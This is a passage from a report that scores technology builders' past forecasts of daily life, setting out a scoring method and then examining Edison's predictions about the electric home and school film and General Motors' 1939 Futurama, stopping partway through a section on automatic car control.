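# How accurate technologists' visions of daily life have proved

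## What counts as a prediction about daily life, and how to score one

For more than a century, people who build technologies have told the public how those technologies would change daily life. In the 1910s Thomas Edison described the electric home and a school without books. General Motors showed visitors to the 1939 World's Fair in New York a model of America in 1960. AT&T, the American telephone company, launched a video telephone in the 1960s and ran television advertisements about the future in the 1990s. Bill Gates of Microsoft published *The Road Ahead* in 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in 1999, and from about 2012 technology companies and carmakers promised driverless cars.

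Each of these is a vision, meaning a connected picture of future daily life made up of many separate claims. A vision is seldom entirely right or wrong, because some of its claims come true on time, some come true decades late and some never do. Judging its accuracy therefore requires separating the claims first.

In this report, a builder is a person or company that makes, funds or sells the technology it makes predictions about. This excludes novelists, professional forecasters and most academics. Builders deserve separate study because they know the technology better than others do, including what already works in the laboratory and what the next version will cost, and because they profit if people believe them. Their knowledge should make their forecasts more accurate, but their financial interest should make them more optimistic, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

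Other forecasters mostly have the opposite problem, which is that they have little at stake in being right. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reported that even for the most prominent exercises, he could find no sign that the people behind them had ever gone back to check. Builders have a lot at stake in their forecasts, but they are rewarded for persuading people now, long before anyone can check.

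### Four kinds of claim

The invented sentence "By 2035 half of homes will have a robot that folds the laundry, and families will have their evenings back" contains at least four predictions, though it reads like one.

A capability claim is a claim that a device or system will be able to do something. Here, a robot will be able to fold laundry, presumably including the mixed loads from a family's dryer and not just identical towels in a laboratory. An adoption claim is about how many people will have the technology, by when and at what price. Here, half of homes will have the robot by 2035, but the price and country are missing. A use claim is about what people will choose to do with the technology. The laundry sentence only implies one, that households with the robot will let it do the folding week after week and won't give up on it when it ruins a sweater. An effect claim is about how life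 will be better or different as a result, such as "families will have their evenings back."

These claims depend on each other. People won't use a robot that can't fold, and it can't free their evenings unless they use it. If each claim has an 80% chance of coming true once the ones it depends on have, the chance that all four come true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The sentence as a whole is then more likely to be false than true, even though each step is plausible.

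The effect claim can also fail when the other three hold. Perhaps laundry never filled the evenings, or families with a robot buy more clothes and wash them more often. Causes are hard to establish, and Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, left out every forecast of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. Nearly all effect claims have that form, so leaving them out would discard the part of the vision that the public cared about. A scorer can still check the weaker claim that the promised change happened at all. Time-use surveys, in which people log what they did through the day, would show whether families in 2035 spend fewer minutes on laundry. If they don't, the effect claim is wrong, but if they do, the robot may or may not be the cause.

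Whether a forecast is about capability or adoption matters just as much. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as fulfilled, because somebody had built one by then, but counts a forecast that they will be commonplace by 2010 as unfulfilled. An audience that heard both forecasts in the same speech would probably take them as the same promise.

The nearest precedent for this sorting comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. According to Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb separated predictions about what technology could do, about technology and the economy, and about technology and culture. The sorting used here also separates use from effect, because people can adopt a device enthusiastically and be no better off.

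Some kinds of prediction may be more accurate than others. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression, based on wide reading but not a count, that past futurists were far better at judging what would be feasible than when. He also thinks they showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences, or which workable inventions would become popular products. If he is even roughly right, a single success rate for a whole vision hides the most interesting difference within it.

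### Horizon, specificity, scorability and base rate

The horizon of a claim is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. A claim made in 2025 about 2035 has a horizon of ten years. Many claims have no date. Arb usually gave an undated prediction the average horizon of the same author's dated ones, which is reasonable for a large batch but close to arbitrary for any single claim.

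Specificity is how many possible futures a claim rules out, through its dates, numbers, prices, devices or suppliers. "Homes will have more helpful machines" rules out almost none. "Half of homes will have a robot that does laundry by 2035" is much more specific, because the proportion of homes, the date, the device and the task each rule out a large share of the remaining futures.

A claim is scorable if two fair judges could agree whether it came true. Muehlhauser compares a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The weather forecast gives specific dates but can't be scored, because nobody knows how accurate "reliable" is. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that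 came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Mullins defined vague words in advance. In her lexicon "soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten, and "significant" growth is anything over 15%. She counted statements with "will" or "likely" as forecasts and excluded those that rested on "may" or "could". Two judges using such a lexicon can agree, but the numbers they agree on come partly from the scorer and only partly from the forecaster. Excluding "may" and "could" is useful when reading builders, who often say "could".

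Even a precise claim can be impossible to score if nobody kept the records. A 1980 forecast said 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the checkers found two sources, and neither had a figure for 2000 itself.

The base rate is how often claims of the same kind come true, or would come true by default. Anyone can build a good record from claims with a high base rate, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, deliberately studied things that rarely change, and a forecaster who always answers "no change" about those will usually be right. Much of daily life also stays the same, so a builder who correctly predicts that most families in 2035 will still cook at home has shown very little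 foresight.

### The choices that change a score

Suppose the laundry robot reaches half of homes in 2040, five years late. Whether the prediction failed depends on how much error the scoring rule allows. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the horizon on either side of the date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. Under that rule, a forecast that is five years off fails on a ten-year horizon but succeeds on a horizon of 17 years or more. A forecast can also fail because the event happens too early. If half of homes had the robot in 2030, a forecast made in 2025 for 2035 would count as a miss, even though 2030 satisfies a claim that says "by 2035".

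A wider margin also makes a blind guess more likely to count as correct. Mullins estimated the success rate of blind guessing by assuming that each event happens within a 59-year span, with every year equally likely. A ten-year forecast with a 30% margin covers seven years, so a guess has a 7 in 59 chance of being right, or 12%. Averaged over all horizons from one to 36 years, the figure is 21%. It falls to 1.6% with no margin and rises to 60% with a margin as long as the horizon. Muehlhauser doesn't find this baseline convincing. One clear weakness is that it assumes every forecast event eventually happens, even though household robots of one sort or another have been described as imminent for a very long time.

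The rule for partial credit changes scores about as much as the rule for lateness does. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had experts grade each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76. Counting every statement graded at least one half as correct gives a score of 81%. If a forecast only had to point to a field where research had advanced and was still going on, the score is 89%. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review, graded ten of its own forecasts from the year before as two hits, five partials and three misses. That is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial is worth nothing, half a point or a whole point.

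Some claims are trivial. Arb graded difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Heinlein got 19 predictions right and 41 wrong over horizons of 30 years or more. Among his difficult predictions, he got one right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's correct predictions either hard to interpret or obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel.

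Trivial claims often get counted as predictions because of how a scorer divides a text. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who helped to grade the book marked the first claim false and the second true, and wondered why they counted as two predictions. Scored as one prediction, the passage is a miss, but splitting it adds a hit for saying that most local roads would stay the same. The count can also vary when software divides the text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked the language model GPT-4o to extract the predictions from a single newspaper article by Asimov, and it returned between six and 17, depending on the run.

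Who judges a prediction may matter most of all. Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave 172 predictions for 2009 from one of Kurzweil's books to outside volunteers. One group of nine rated predictions "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of its assessments, and a second group did so in 30%. The lists differ, which accounts for some of the gap, but much of it must come from Kurzweil's generosity to himself. Independent judges also disagree with each other, most of all about vague claims. In the study that Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts largely agreed about "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", but their judgments of "new techniques for keeping physically fit" varied widely.

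Judges sometimes disagree about a score because one reads the prediction as a claim about capability and another as a claim about adoption. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb's scorers marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's article objected. The prediction was right about capability, since Yuri Gagarin went into orbit 12 years later, but wrong about adoption, since ordinary people were not travelling in space by 1999 and still are not.

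The last choice is when to judge a prediction. A claim about 2009 that was false that year may be true ten years later, so a scorer who judges late will be more lenient than one who judges on time. Some scorers judge early. Kott and Perconti, for example, published their grades for 2020 predictions in 2018.

Kott and Perconti recommend scoring whether a technology is ready, because readiness is easier to judge than adoption, which depends on markets and competitors. That makes sense for an army deciding what to research, but it would be a mistake for visions of daily life, which are mostly about what people will buy and use. They also point out that technologies nobody predicted don't appear in the score, whatever rule is used to score claims.

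### The rule for the six cases

For each of the six visions listed at the start, this report quotes or closely paraphrases the builder's claims from their first source, because later retellings tend to make claims sound better, and gives the date of each claim. It then classifies each claim as one about capability, adoption, use or effect, and compares it with a measured outcome, such as a share of households or a number of vehicles on the road. If a claim came true late, stating how many years late is more useful than just calling it wrong.

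These six cases are famous, and were chosen because their texts and outcomes are well documented. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. Famous visions are prone to this problem because people tend to remember forecasts that were strikingly right or comically wrong. Karnofsky tried to avoid it by choosing three writers who were famous for their fiction, but a set that includes Edison and Gates has no similar safeguard. The six cases can show in detail where a builder's vision was right or wrong, but estimating a general success rate requires larger collections of forecasts.

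## Edison on the electric home and the school without books, 1912 to 1922

Thomas Edison (1847–1931) was in his sixties and probably the best-known inventor in the United States when he told magazines that electricity would free women from most housework and that film would replace schoolbooks. He gave no date for the first prediction and about ten years for the second. Because he made both in the same period, about technologies he had helped to invent, they offer an early test of whether vague predictions prove more accurate than dated ones.

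### What Edison said, and when

In *The Woman of the Future*, an interview with the journalist Edward Marshall in the October 1912 issue of *Good Housekeeping*, Edison predicted that the housewife of the future would be "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer". She would be neither "a slave to servants nor herself a drudge", and she would give the home less attention because it would need less. Electricity and other mechanical forces would save "a large portion of the aggregate of woman's energy" for broader and more constructive work. The passage contains no date, price or number of homes. The archive that edits his papers reprints it in *Edison's Speculations on the Future*.

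Edison's vision of film in schools grew over a series of interviews, which Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces to their first printings. In July 1911 he told *Moving Picture World* only that film would "largely supplement the art of printing". By November he had a business plan, which he described to *Harper's Weekly*. A studio as big as the Metropolitan Opera House would film thousands of educational dramas, and a school would rent a set of pictures for eight dollars a week. In March 1912 he said he had listed about 4,000 subjects suitable for children and would film them all.

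In a July 1913 interview in the *New York Dramatic Mirror*, Edison said books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools" and predicted, "Our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years." A Utah newspaper ran the same interview as *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*. Educational Film Magazine's *Edison, Education, and Movies* (1921) reports that when an interviewer asked him in 1919 whether he still believed movies would replace textbooks, he said yes, and that film teaching would need no books except guides for the teacher.

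The usual version of this quotation dates from 1922. Edison said that film would in a few years "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of text-books in our schools", and that schoolbooks were about 2% efficient while film could reach 100%. Most writers who quote this take it from *Teachers and Machines* (1986) by Larry Cuban, a historian of education, where it heads a chapter. Cuban took it from a 1939 book on history teaching by Harry Wise, who took it from Hugh Weir's interview with Edison in *McClure's* for November 1922. A shorter version had appeared a month earlier in *The Musical Monitor*. The copies omit a sentence in which Edison called books clumsy, which matters little, but one later writer dated the remark to 1910 without giving a source.

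Edison gave a ten-year deadline in 1913 and again in *Collier's* in February 1925, but not in the 1922 text. In *Collier's*, he said that within ten years textbooks, as the main way of teaching, would be as obsolete "as the horse and carriage are now". Lapham's Quarterly dates the same words to 1921 in an excerpt titled *Missed Opportunity*, but Muninn cites the *Collier's* printing, which puts the deadline in 1935. The 1913 deadline passed in July 1923. A few months earlier he was saying "in a few years", and less than two years after it passed he set a new ten-year deadline.

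Some people later accused Edison of predicting the end of teachers. William Jamison, who worked with him throughout his film years, wrote in *Edison Tried It, Too* (1943) that he had never seen a direct quotation of Edison saying this. But Edison came close when he told *Harper's Weekly* that a school couldn't hire much of a teacher for the eight dollars a week his films would cost.

### What he stood to gain

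Edison founded the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York in 1880 and was famous for electric light. But his electrical manufacturing business became part of General Electric in 1892, under other people's control, so by 1912 he had less to gain from the electric home.

Edison had a direct financial interest in film. His company ran a film studio in the Bronx, and around 1912 it brought out the Home Kinetoscope, a small projector whose film carried three parallel rows of pictures. According to Jamison in The Educational Screen, a colleague named Bill Waddell began it as a toy for children, and Edison turned it into a machine for adults to use in homes and classrooms. Edison often made his school predictions while promoting it. NYU's *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes part of his enthusiasm to this financial interest.

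Edison's commercial interest can't have been the whole reason for his optimism. By 1925 he had left the film business and had nothing to sell to schools, yet his forecast was as bold as the one from 1913. Jamison's explanation is that Edison, who had little formal schooling and taught himself, couldn't believe that anyone would refuse knowledge once it was in front of them. If that is right, he was generalising from his own very unusual experience as a learner.

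### Why the machines saved effort but not time

About one American home in six had electricity in 1912, and about two in three had it by 1930. Appliances followed unevenly. A 1926 market survey in Zanesville, Ohio, found vacuum cleaners in slightly more than half of households and electric washing machines in just over a quarter. By 1941, 52% of American households owned a washing machine or could use one in their building, and by 1960, 70% had a vacuum cleaner.

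Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, which summarizes the argument of the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's book *More Work for Mother* (1983), reports that small studies from the 1910s to the 1930s found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week. Larger surveys half a century later found the same figure for women without a paid job, and about 35 hours for those who worked full time. The sociologist Joann Vanek had already reported this pattern in Scientific American's *Time Spent in Housework* (1974).

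Laundry is the clearest case, taking the average housewife 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. Before the electric washer, many households, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial steam laundry. Once a family owned a machine, the housewife's labour looked free, and the work moved back into the home. Families also began to wash far more. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers started to change their underwear daily instead of weekly. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

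The vacuum cleaner arrived as household servants were becoming scarce. Their number in the United States fell from 1.85 million in 1910 (one for every 11 households) to 1.41 million in 1920 (one for every 17), and immigration restrictions then cut the supply further. General Electric told buyers in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or ask for more money. Edison was right that the housewife of the future would be free of servants, but in families that had kept a maid, the housewife took over the maid's work. Poorer families, which had never had a maid, mostly used the machine to keep larger homes cleaner.

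The car added travel to housework. Grocers, bakers and doctors had once come to the house, but they stopped as more families bought cars. One time-use researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

The machines were still useful, and the washer ended the exhausting work of wringing sheets by hand. Edison promised to save women's energy, which is different from saving their time. Even the energy savings did not come right away. One early home economist fitted a student with a device for measuring metabolism and found that cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner took more effort than using a hard broom.

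### What changed later, and who did the work

Later researchers have challenged the claim that housework hours stayed flat. Vanek had used published tables of time diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected between 1924 and 1932. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared the original diaries, many of which survive in the National Archives, with modern ones. They found that rural women's cooking and cleaning time kept falling, though more childcare and shopping offset part of the fall. They attribute most of the shift to changes in behaviour, which partly reflect labour-saving machines, rather than to smaller families or women's paid jobs.

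This evidence is stronger than Vanek's, although it covers only rural women. It is also closer to Cowan's account than it first appears, because she describes the same extra shopping. Much of the disagreement is about whether a trip to the supermarket counts as housework.

In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, Ramey (2009) linked old diary studies to recent surveys to estimate the hours of work the whole population did at home. Women of prime working age did about six hours less work at home per week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. So two-thirds of the fall came after 1965, long after most homes had electricity.

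One reason is that more women took jobs. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. If a full-time housewife does about 55 hours of housework a week and an employed woman about 35, moving a quarter of married women into jobs lowers the average by about five hours, even if neither group changes its habits. Cowan's finding that housewives' hours stayed flat and Ramey's finding that the average for all women fell can therefore both be correct.

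Men did part of the remaining work at home. Ramey found that prime-age men did 13 more hours of it a week in 2005 than in 1900. *Interpreting Changing Household Patterns* (The Society Pages, 2015) summarises time diaries from 1965 to 2012, which show a steep fall in women's hours and a smaller rise in men's, with much less change after 1985. The average time spent on work at home across the entire population rose slightly during the century.

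Women still do more housework than men. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025 women aged 15 and over averaged 2.38 hours a day on household activities and men 1.58. That is about 17 hours a week for women and 11 for men. The gap is wider for cooking and cleaning alone, at about 12 hours a week for women and six for men. On an average day, 48% of women and 24% of men did some housework such as cleaning or laundry.

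The same survey allows a rough check of Edison's "broader, more constructive fields." Women averaged 2.84 hours a day on paid work and related activities and 2.38 on household activities. Shopping and looking after family members bring the unpaid total to 3.76 hours, more than the time spent on paid work. Women now put much of their energy into work outside the home, but they put even more into running it.

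It is less clear how much credit electricity deserves. Cowan argues that women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances only made it physically possible to hold a job and run a house. She gives a good deal of the credit to vaccines and antibiotics, because nursing sick children had been one of the heaviest parts of housework. A case of measles could keep a child in bed for a month. Edison mentioned only electricity and "other mechanical forces".

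### Film in the classroom

Edison conceded in 1925 that "the entertainment and commercial purposes have won". He blamed schools, saying he lost interest when "the educators failed to respond".

Edison planned films on 4,000 subjects, from mathematics to morality, but never made most of them. Jamison lists 18 of his teaching films, mainly nature studies such as "The Housefly" and "Sea Lions", and the full number was probably somewhat higher. At five dollars a foot, which Jamison thought was a very low estimate of production costs, 4,000 single reels of about 1,000 feet each would have cost at least $20 million. A school paying eight dollars a week for a 40-week year would bring in $320, so Edison would have needed the equivalent of 62,500 schools renting for a year just to cover production. Jamison says the school market hardly existed then.

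*Motion Pictures in Education*, an early handbook, blamed the slow growth of school film partly on a shortage of producers who understood both teaching and film-making. Jamison thought Edison's remarks about textbooks offended teachers so much that many of them ignored his practical ideas as well.

In his history of the decades that followed, Cuban concluded that most teachers used film only occasionally. The obstacles he describes were that teachers often didn't know how to work the equipment, films and projectors were expensive, projectors weren't available when teachers wanted them, and it was hard to find a film that fitted the lesson.

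Online video has removed most of these obstacles, since a teacher with a screen can find and play a clip in a minute. Muninn observes that video now has a prominent place in many kinds of teaching and that this may partly vindicate Edison. His 1911 claim that film would supplement print has proved right, but his later claim that it would replace the textbook as the main way of teaching has not, since pupils still read a great deal, on paper or on a screen.

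### Did the vaguer vision do better?

| Kind of claim | Electric home (1912, no date) | School film (1913 and 1925, ten years each) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | True. Machines could wash clothes and clean carpets by the 1920s. | Partly true. Film could teach some subjects well, but Edison promised all of them. |
| Adoption | Edison gave no figure. Half of households had access to a washing machine by 1941. | False by 1923 and by 1935. |
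| Use | True, though households used the machines to wash and clean more. | False. Teachers showed films now and then. |
| Effect | Largely true for women, but most of the fall in hours came after 1965. | False. Textbooks were still in use at both deadlines. |

Edison's vision of the electric home clearly did better than his vision of the schools, partly because it was easier to satisfy. It would have failed under the ten-year deadline he gave the schools, because in 1922 most homes had no electricity and housewives' hours had hardly changed. The verdict also depends on which work is counted, since the vision succeeded if judged by women's cooking and cleaning, but the average for all work at home, by everyone, went up.

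Edison's vision of the school without books failed because he said books would become "obsolete", not because he got the date wrong. Both forecasts miss even with Mullins's 30% margin, which would have accepted any year from 1920 to 1926 for the first and from 1932 to 1938 for the second. Even without a deadline, the claim is still false more than a century later. Edison's milder wording of 1911 came true, though a few educational films in each school might have been enough to satisfy it.

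Loose wording only partly explains the success of Edison's vision of the home. Women's work at home fell by about 18 hours a week, when it could have stayed the same. One plausible reason is that many different machines could reduce the work, and a family could buy each one without asking anybody. Film could replace textbooks only if producers, school boards and teachers all changed what they did at about the same time. Two cases are too few to show that this difference matters in general.

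Smithsonian magazine's *Thomas Edison's Brief Stint As A Homemaker* reprints nine predictions that Edison gave *The New York Times* in November 1908, which allow a rough check of his accuracy. The two with dates both failed. He said that electric trains would replace the locomotive on all main lines in perhaps 15 or 20 years, but American railways ran steam engines into the 1950s and then mostly switched to diesel. He also said that within 20 or 30 years concrete would give a labourer on $1.50 a day a better house than a man on $10 a day had in 1908. Edison owned a cement company at the time, and his concrete houses failed largely because the reusable metal moulds were hard to make.

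Some of Edison's undated predictions came true fairly quickly, including talking pictures and aircraft that might carry the mail. His prediction that medicine would entirely master tuberculosis and cancer has not come true.

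## General Motors' Futurama: the America of 1960 as shown in 1939

General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, built a miniature America of 1960 for the New York World's Fair, which opened on 30 April 1939. Visitors to the company's pavilion sat in armchairs on a conveyor belt and rode past the model for about 15 minutes while a speaker in each chair played a recorded commentary. GM called the ride Futurama, and visitors left with a badge that read "I have seen the future".

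GM hired Norman Bel Geddes (1893–1958), a theatre set designer turned industrial designer, to create Futurama. According to Rejeski's *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair*, the model had 500,000 buildings, more than a million trees and 50,000 cars, over 10,000 of them moving. He reports that the ride drew 28,000 people a day. That makes 5.2 million over the 185 days of the fair's first season, consistent with the Federal Highway Administration's figure of over 5 million. The fair reopened in 1940, so the final total was higher.

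GM stood to sell more cars if the country built better roads. Two years before the fair, the traffic researcher Miller McClintock had calculated that Americans could buy 5 to 10 million more cars if they had an efficient street system. GM's expertise was in cars, but Futurama mostly showed roads, which governments would have to pay for. Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and bridges, called the exhibit beautiful but impractical and told people to think of the bond issue it would need.

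### The claims for 1960

In *Predictions of how technology will impact traffic and safety*, Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher who used to work for GM, transcribes parts of the narration from GM's film of the ride. Bel Geddes's 1940 book *Magic Motorways* gives a fuller account of how the motorways would work.

GM hedged its claims. The narrator called the model "an artistic conception which may undergo many changes", and Bel Geddes wrote that the 1960 date was arbitrary, since engineers could build the motorways at once. Mullins's rule, which drops statements that rest on "may", would exclude much of the ride. Bel Geddes made firmer predictions in the book, writing that the cars and highways of 1960 "will" correct drivers' mistakes and that a coast-to-coast trip in a day "will be done".

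| Claim for 1960 | In 1960 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways with seven lanes each way: four at 50 mph, two at 75 and one at 100 (capability and adoption) | About 10,000 miles of Interstate motorway open, mostly with two lanes each way and none for 100 mph | Nearly 49,000 miles of Interstate. The highest speed limit in the country is 85 mph, on a Texas toll road. |
| Automatic control of spacing and lanes in all cars (capability and adoption) | GM had tested a car that followed a buried wire. | Many cars can keep their distance and their lane, but the driver usually has to supervise. |
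| Crossings without loss of speed, with turns at up to 50 mph (capability) | True for through traffic on motorways | Still true for through traffic, though many turning ramps are slower |
| Raised pavements above city streets (adoption) | Very rare | Networks of raised walkways in a few cities, such as Minneapolis |
| Atlantic to Pacific by road in 24 hours (capability) | Several days for most drivers | About 43 hours at 65 mph without stopping |
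| 38 million cars (adoption) | 61.7 million | More than 280 million vehicles of all kinds |
| No collisions and no congestion on the motorways (effect) | About 36,000 deaths on all roads | About 39,000 deaths on all roads in 2024, and daily congestion in most large cities |

The 24-hour crossing doesn't fit Bel Geddes's other figures. He described a truck that leaves Chesapeake Bay with oysters at 5:15 one afternoon and reaches San Francisco in time for dinner the next day. Elsewhere in the book he allowed nine hours from Washington to Chicago and about 18 from Chicago to San Francisco, for a total of 27. The extra three hours probably reflect the time difference between Washington and San Francisco. The claim was still bold, since he said many motorists in 1940 took ten days to cross the country.

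Bel Geddes also wrote that by 1960 air conditioning would be as common as heating, but only about 12% of American homes had it that year, compared with nearly 90% now. He thought the average person would be "flying about in a small mosquito plane" if transport kept advancing at the same rate. Clothes would be so cheap that nobody would bother to wash them, and a small town might put its shops, doctor, cinema and mayor in one 18-storey building. He was right that artificial fibres would become a major industry.

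### More cars than a carmaker expected

GM's souvenir booklet forecast 38 million "motorcars" for 1960, "almost a third more than in 1940". The Museum of the City of New York's *I have seen the future* compares this with 74.4 million cars in 1960 and concludes that the real number was nearly twice the forecast. But FHWA's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 61.7 million cars for that year, and 73.9 million vehicles including trucks and buses, so the museum's figure is close to the total for all vehicles. GM's forecast must have been for cars alone, because 38 million is only 17% more than the 32.5 million vehicles of all kinds in 1940.

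Even counting only cars, there were 1.6 times as many in 1960 as GM expected. The country passed GM's forecast of 38 million during 1950, ten years early, even though factories had stopped making cars for most of the war. That counts as a miss under Mullins's 30% margin, which would accept any year from 1954 to 1966.

GM guessed too low, although a company that sells cars might have been expected to guess too high. The Depression may have influenced its forecast. The number of cars grew by only 19% between 1930 and 1940, and two more decades at that rate would have given 39 million. McClintock's highest estimate, added to the cars on the road in 1937, comes to about 35 million.

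About two-fifths of the error in the car forecast came from underestimating population growth, and three-fifths from underestimating car ownership per person. Bel Geddes cited an estimate that the population would grow by 15 million by 1960, but it grew by about 47 million, partly because of the baby boom. There was one car for every 4.8 Americans in 1940. The population and car forecasts together imply one for every 3.9 in 1960, but the actual figure was one for every 2.9.

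Bel Geddes did much better on traffic, which he said experts expected to double. Americans drove about 302 billion miles in 1940 and 719 billion, 2.4 times as many, in 1960, and cars and motorcycles accounted for 587 billion of the 1960 total, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Automobile Profile*. But the forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. A 38% increase in cars and a doubling of traffic implied that each car would go about 45% further. In fact the average vehicle went only about 5% further in 1960 than in 1940, but the number of vehicles grew much more than forecast.

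### Did Futurama help to build the Interstates?

The Interstate System, the national motorway network, looks like Futurama's clearest success. The museum says that President Franklin Roosevelt sought Bel Geddes's advice, and that the highway act of 1944 bears "remarkable conceptual similarities" to his network. If so, GM's exhibit helped to bring about the motorways it depicted.

Futurama probably had little influence on the federal highway plan, because work on the plan began before the fair opened. Mertz, in a history for FHWA, judges that Roosevelt did draw three lines east to west and three north to south on a map, as legend has it. FHWA reports that he gave such a map to Thomas MacDonald, chief of the Bureau of Public Roads, in February 1938. Congress ordered a study of superhighways that year, and Roosevelt sent it the Bureau's report in April 1939, the month the fair opened. The report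 proposed 26,700 miles of toll-free motorways between regions. Bel Geddes knew the federal plans well enough to draw the Bureau's routes on his own map for comparison.

Norman Bel Geddes, who designed Futurama, wanted motorways to stay outside cities and connect to them by feeder roads, but the Bureau of Public Roads wanted them to go into and through all large cities. He planned for the traffic of the next half century, while the staff of Thomas MacDonald, the Bureau's chief, thought that limited money should go to needs they could already measure. In *Interregional Highways Indicated by State-Wide Highway Planning Surveys*, Fairbank (1939) wrote for the Bureau that the new network was not the most essential part of its plan. *Business Week* reported in September 1939 that the Bureau was inclined to "pooh-pooh" Futurama.

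The Bureau mostly got its way. Congress authorised a system of up to 40,000 miles in 1944, following the federal report *Interregional Highways*, but provided no separate money for it. The money came with the act of 1956, which *The Man Who Changed America, Part II* (Weingroff, 2003) credits to President Eisenhower. By 1993 the system had 42,800 miles (Weingroff, 1993, *A peaceful campaign of progress and reform*). It lacks Futurama's most distinctive features, such as the 100 mph lanes, the automatic control and the rule that motorways keep out of cities. The parts that governments did build, such as separated directions of traffic and crossings without traffic lights, already existed on a few roads in 1939 or were in the federal plans.

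GM was less strict than its designer about keeping express roads out of cities. NYC Urbanism's *Futurama, City of 1960* quotes GM on routing them through cities so that they would displace "outmoded business sections and undesirable slums". Many cities did build motorways through poor districts. In 1969 Fredric Appel, writing in *National Geographic*, listed the displacement of city residents among the drawbacks of new freeways.

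Futurama may have had more effect on public opinion. Rejeski argues that it changed what people thought was possible, at a time when there was little obvious demand for cross-country roads. In 1940 only about 2,500 cars a day were travelling from the Pacific Coast to places beyond the neighbouring states. His argument is plausible, but he offers no polls from before and after the fair, and the highway funding came 17 years and a world war later. The ideas did stay in circulation. The University of Texas at Austin's *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956* records that the editors of a car-industry magazine repeated many of them in a 1956 special report on the superhighway programme, some word for word and without credit.

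Rejeski also writes that the America of 1960 looked a lot like the model. That is a fair description of the suburbs. Bel Geddes expected cities to become places of work and people to live further out, and the share of Americans living in suburbs rose from about 15% in 1940 to about 31% in 1960. But he imagined those suburbs as planned communities, with homes placed to catch the sun and streets closed to through traffic.

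### Why the roads didn't end congestion

Bel Geddes wrote that his motorways would make collisions impossible and eliminate congestion. Annual traffic deaths rose from the 32,400 he cited to about 36,000 in 1960, but people were driving so much more that deaths per mile had fallen by more than half. Roads that separate opposing traffic contributed to that decline.

The forecast about congestion failed more clearly. In a 2006 essay on old transport forecasts, the Federal Highway Administration retells an example that Paul Cherington, a Harvard professor of transportation, gave Appel in 1969. The Shirley Highway, which runs into Washington from Virginia, opened in 1949 with four lanes and was jammed every day. The authorities widened it to six lanes. Developers then built blocks of flats along it, five times as many people used it, and it jammed again.

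Bel Geddes understood this mechanism, and complained in his book that building more roads between crowded places "only results in encouraging still more traffic". He thought his motorways would escape the problem because they would run through empty country and draw people away from the crowded east. But he also expected them to pay for themselves "by stimulating the use of motor vehicles", and once people had moved and bought cars, the new places could become crowded too. The roads did not make traffic easy, but they were still useful to the people who made the extra trips.

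### Tyres, drivers or electronics?

In 1939 GM's narrator told visitors that "automatic radio control" kept cars a safe distance apart and that experts in towers would advise drivers by radio when to change lanes. In the book, the driver presses a button and the motorway then controls the car. GM kept working on the idea, and in the late 1950s it demonstrated a car that steered itself along a wire buried in the road. It later demonstrated a system that also controlled spacing and braked for obstacles. In 1969 Appel listed computer-controlled highways as almost certain.

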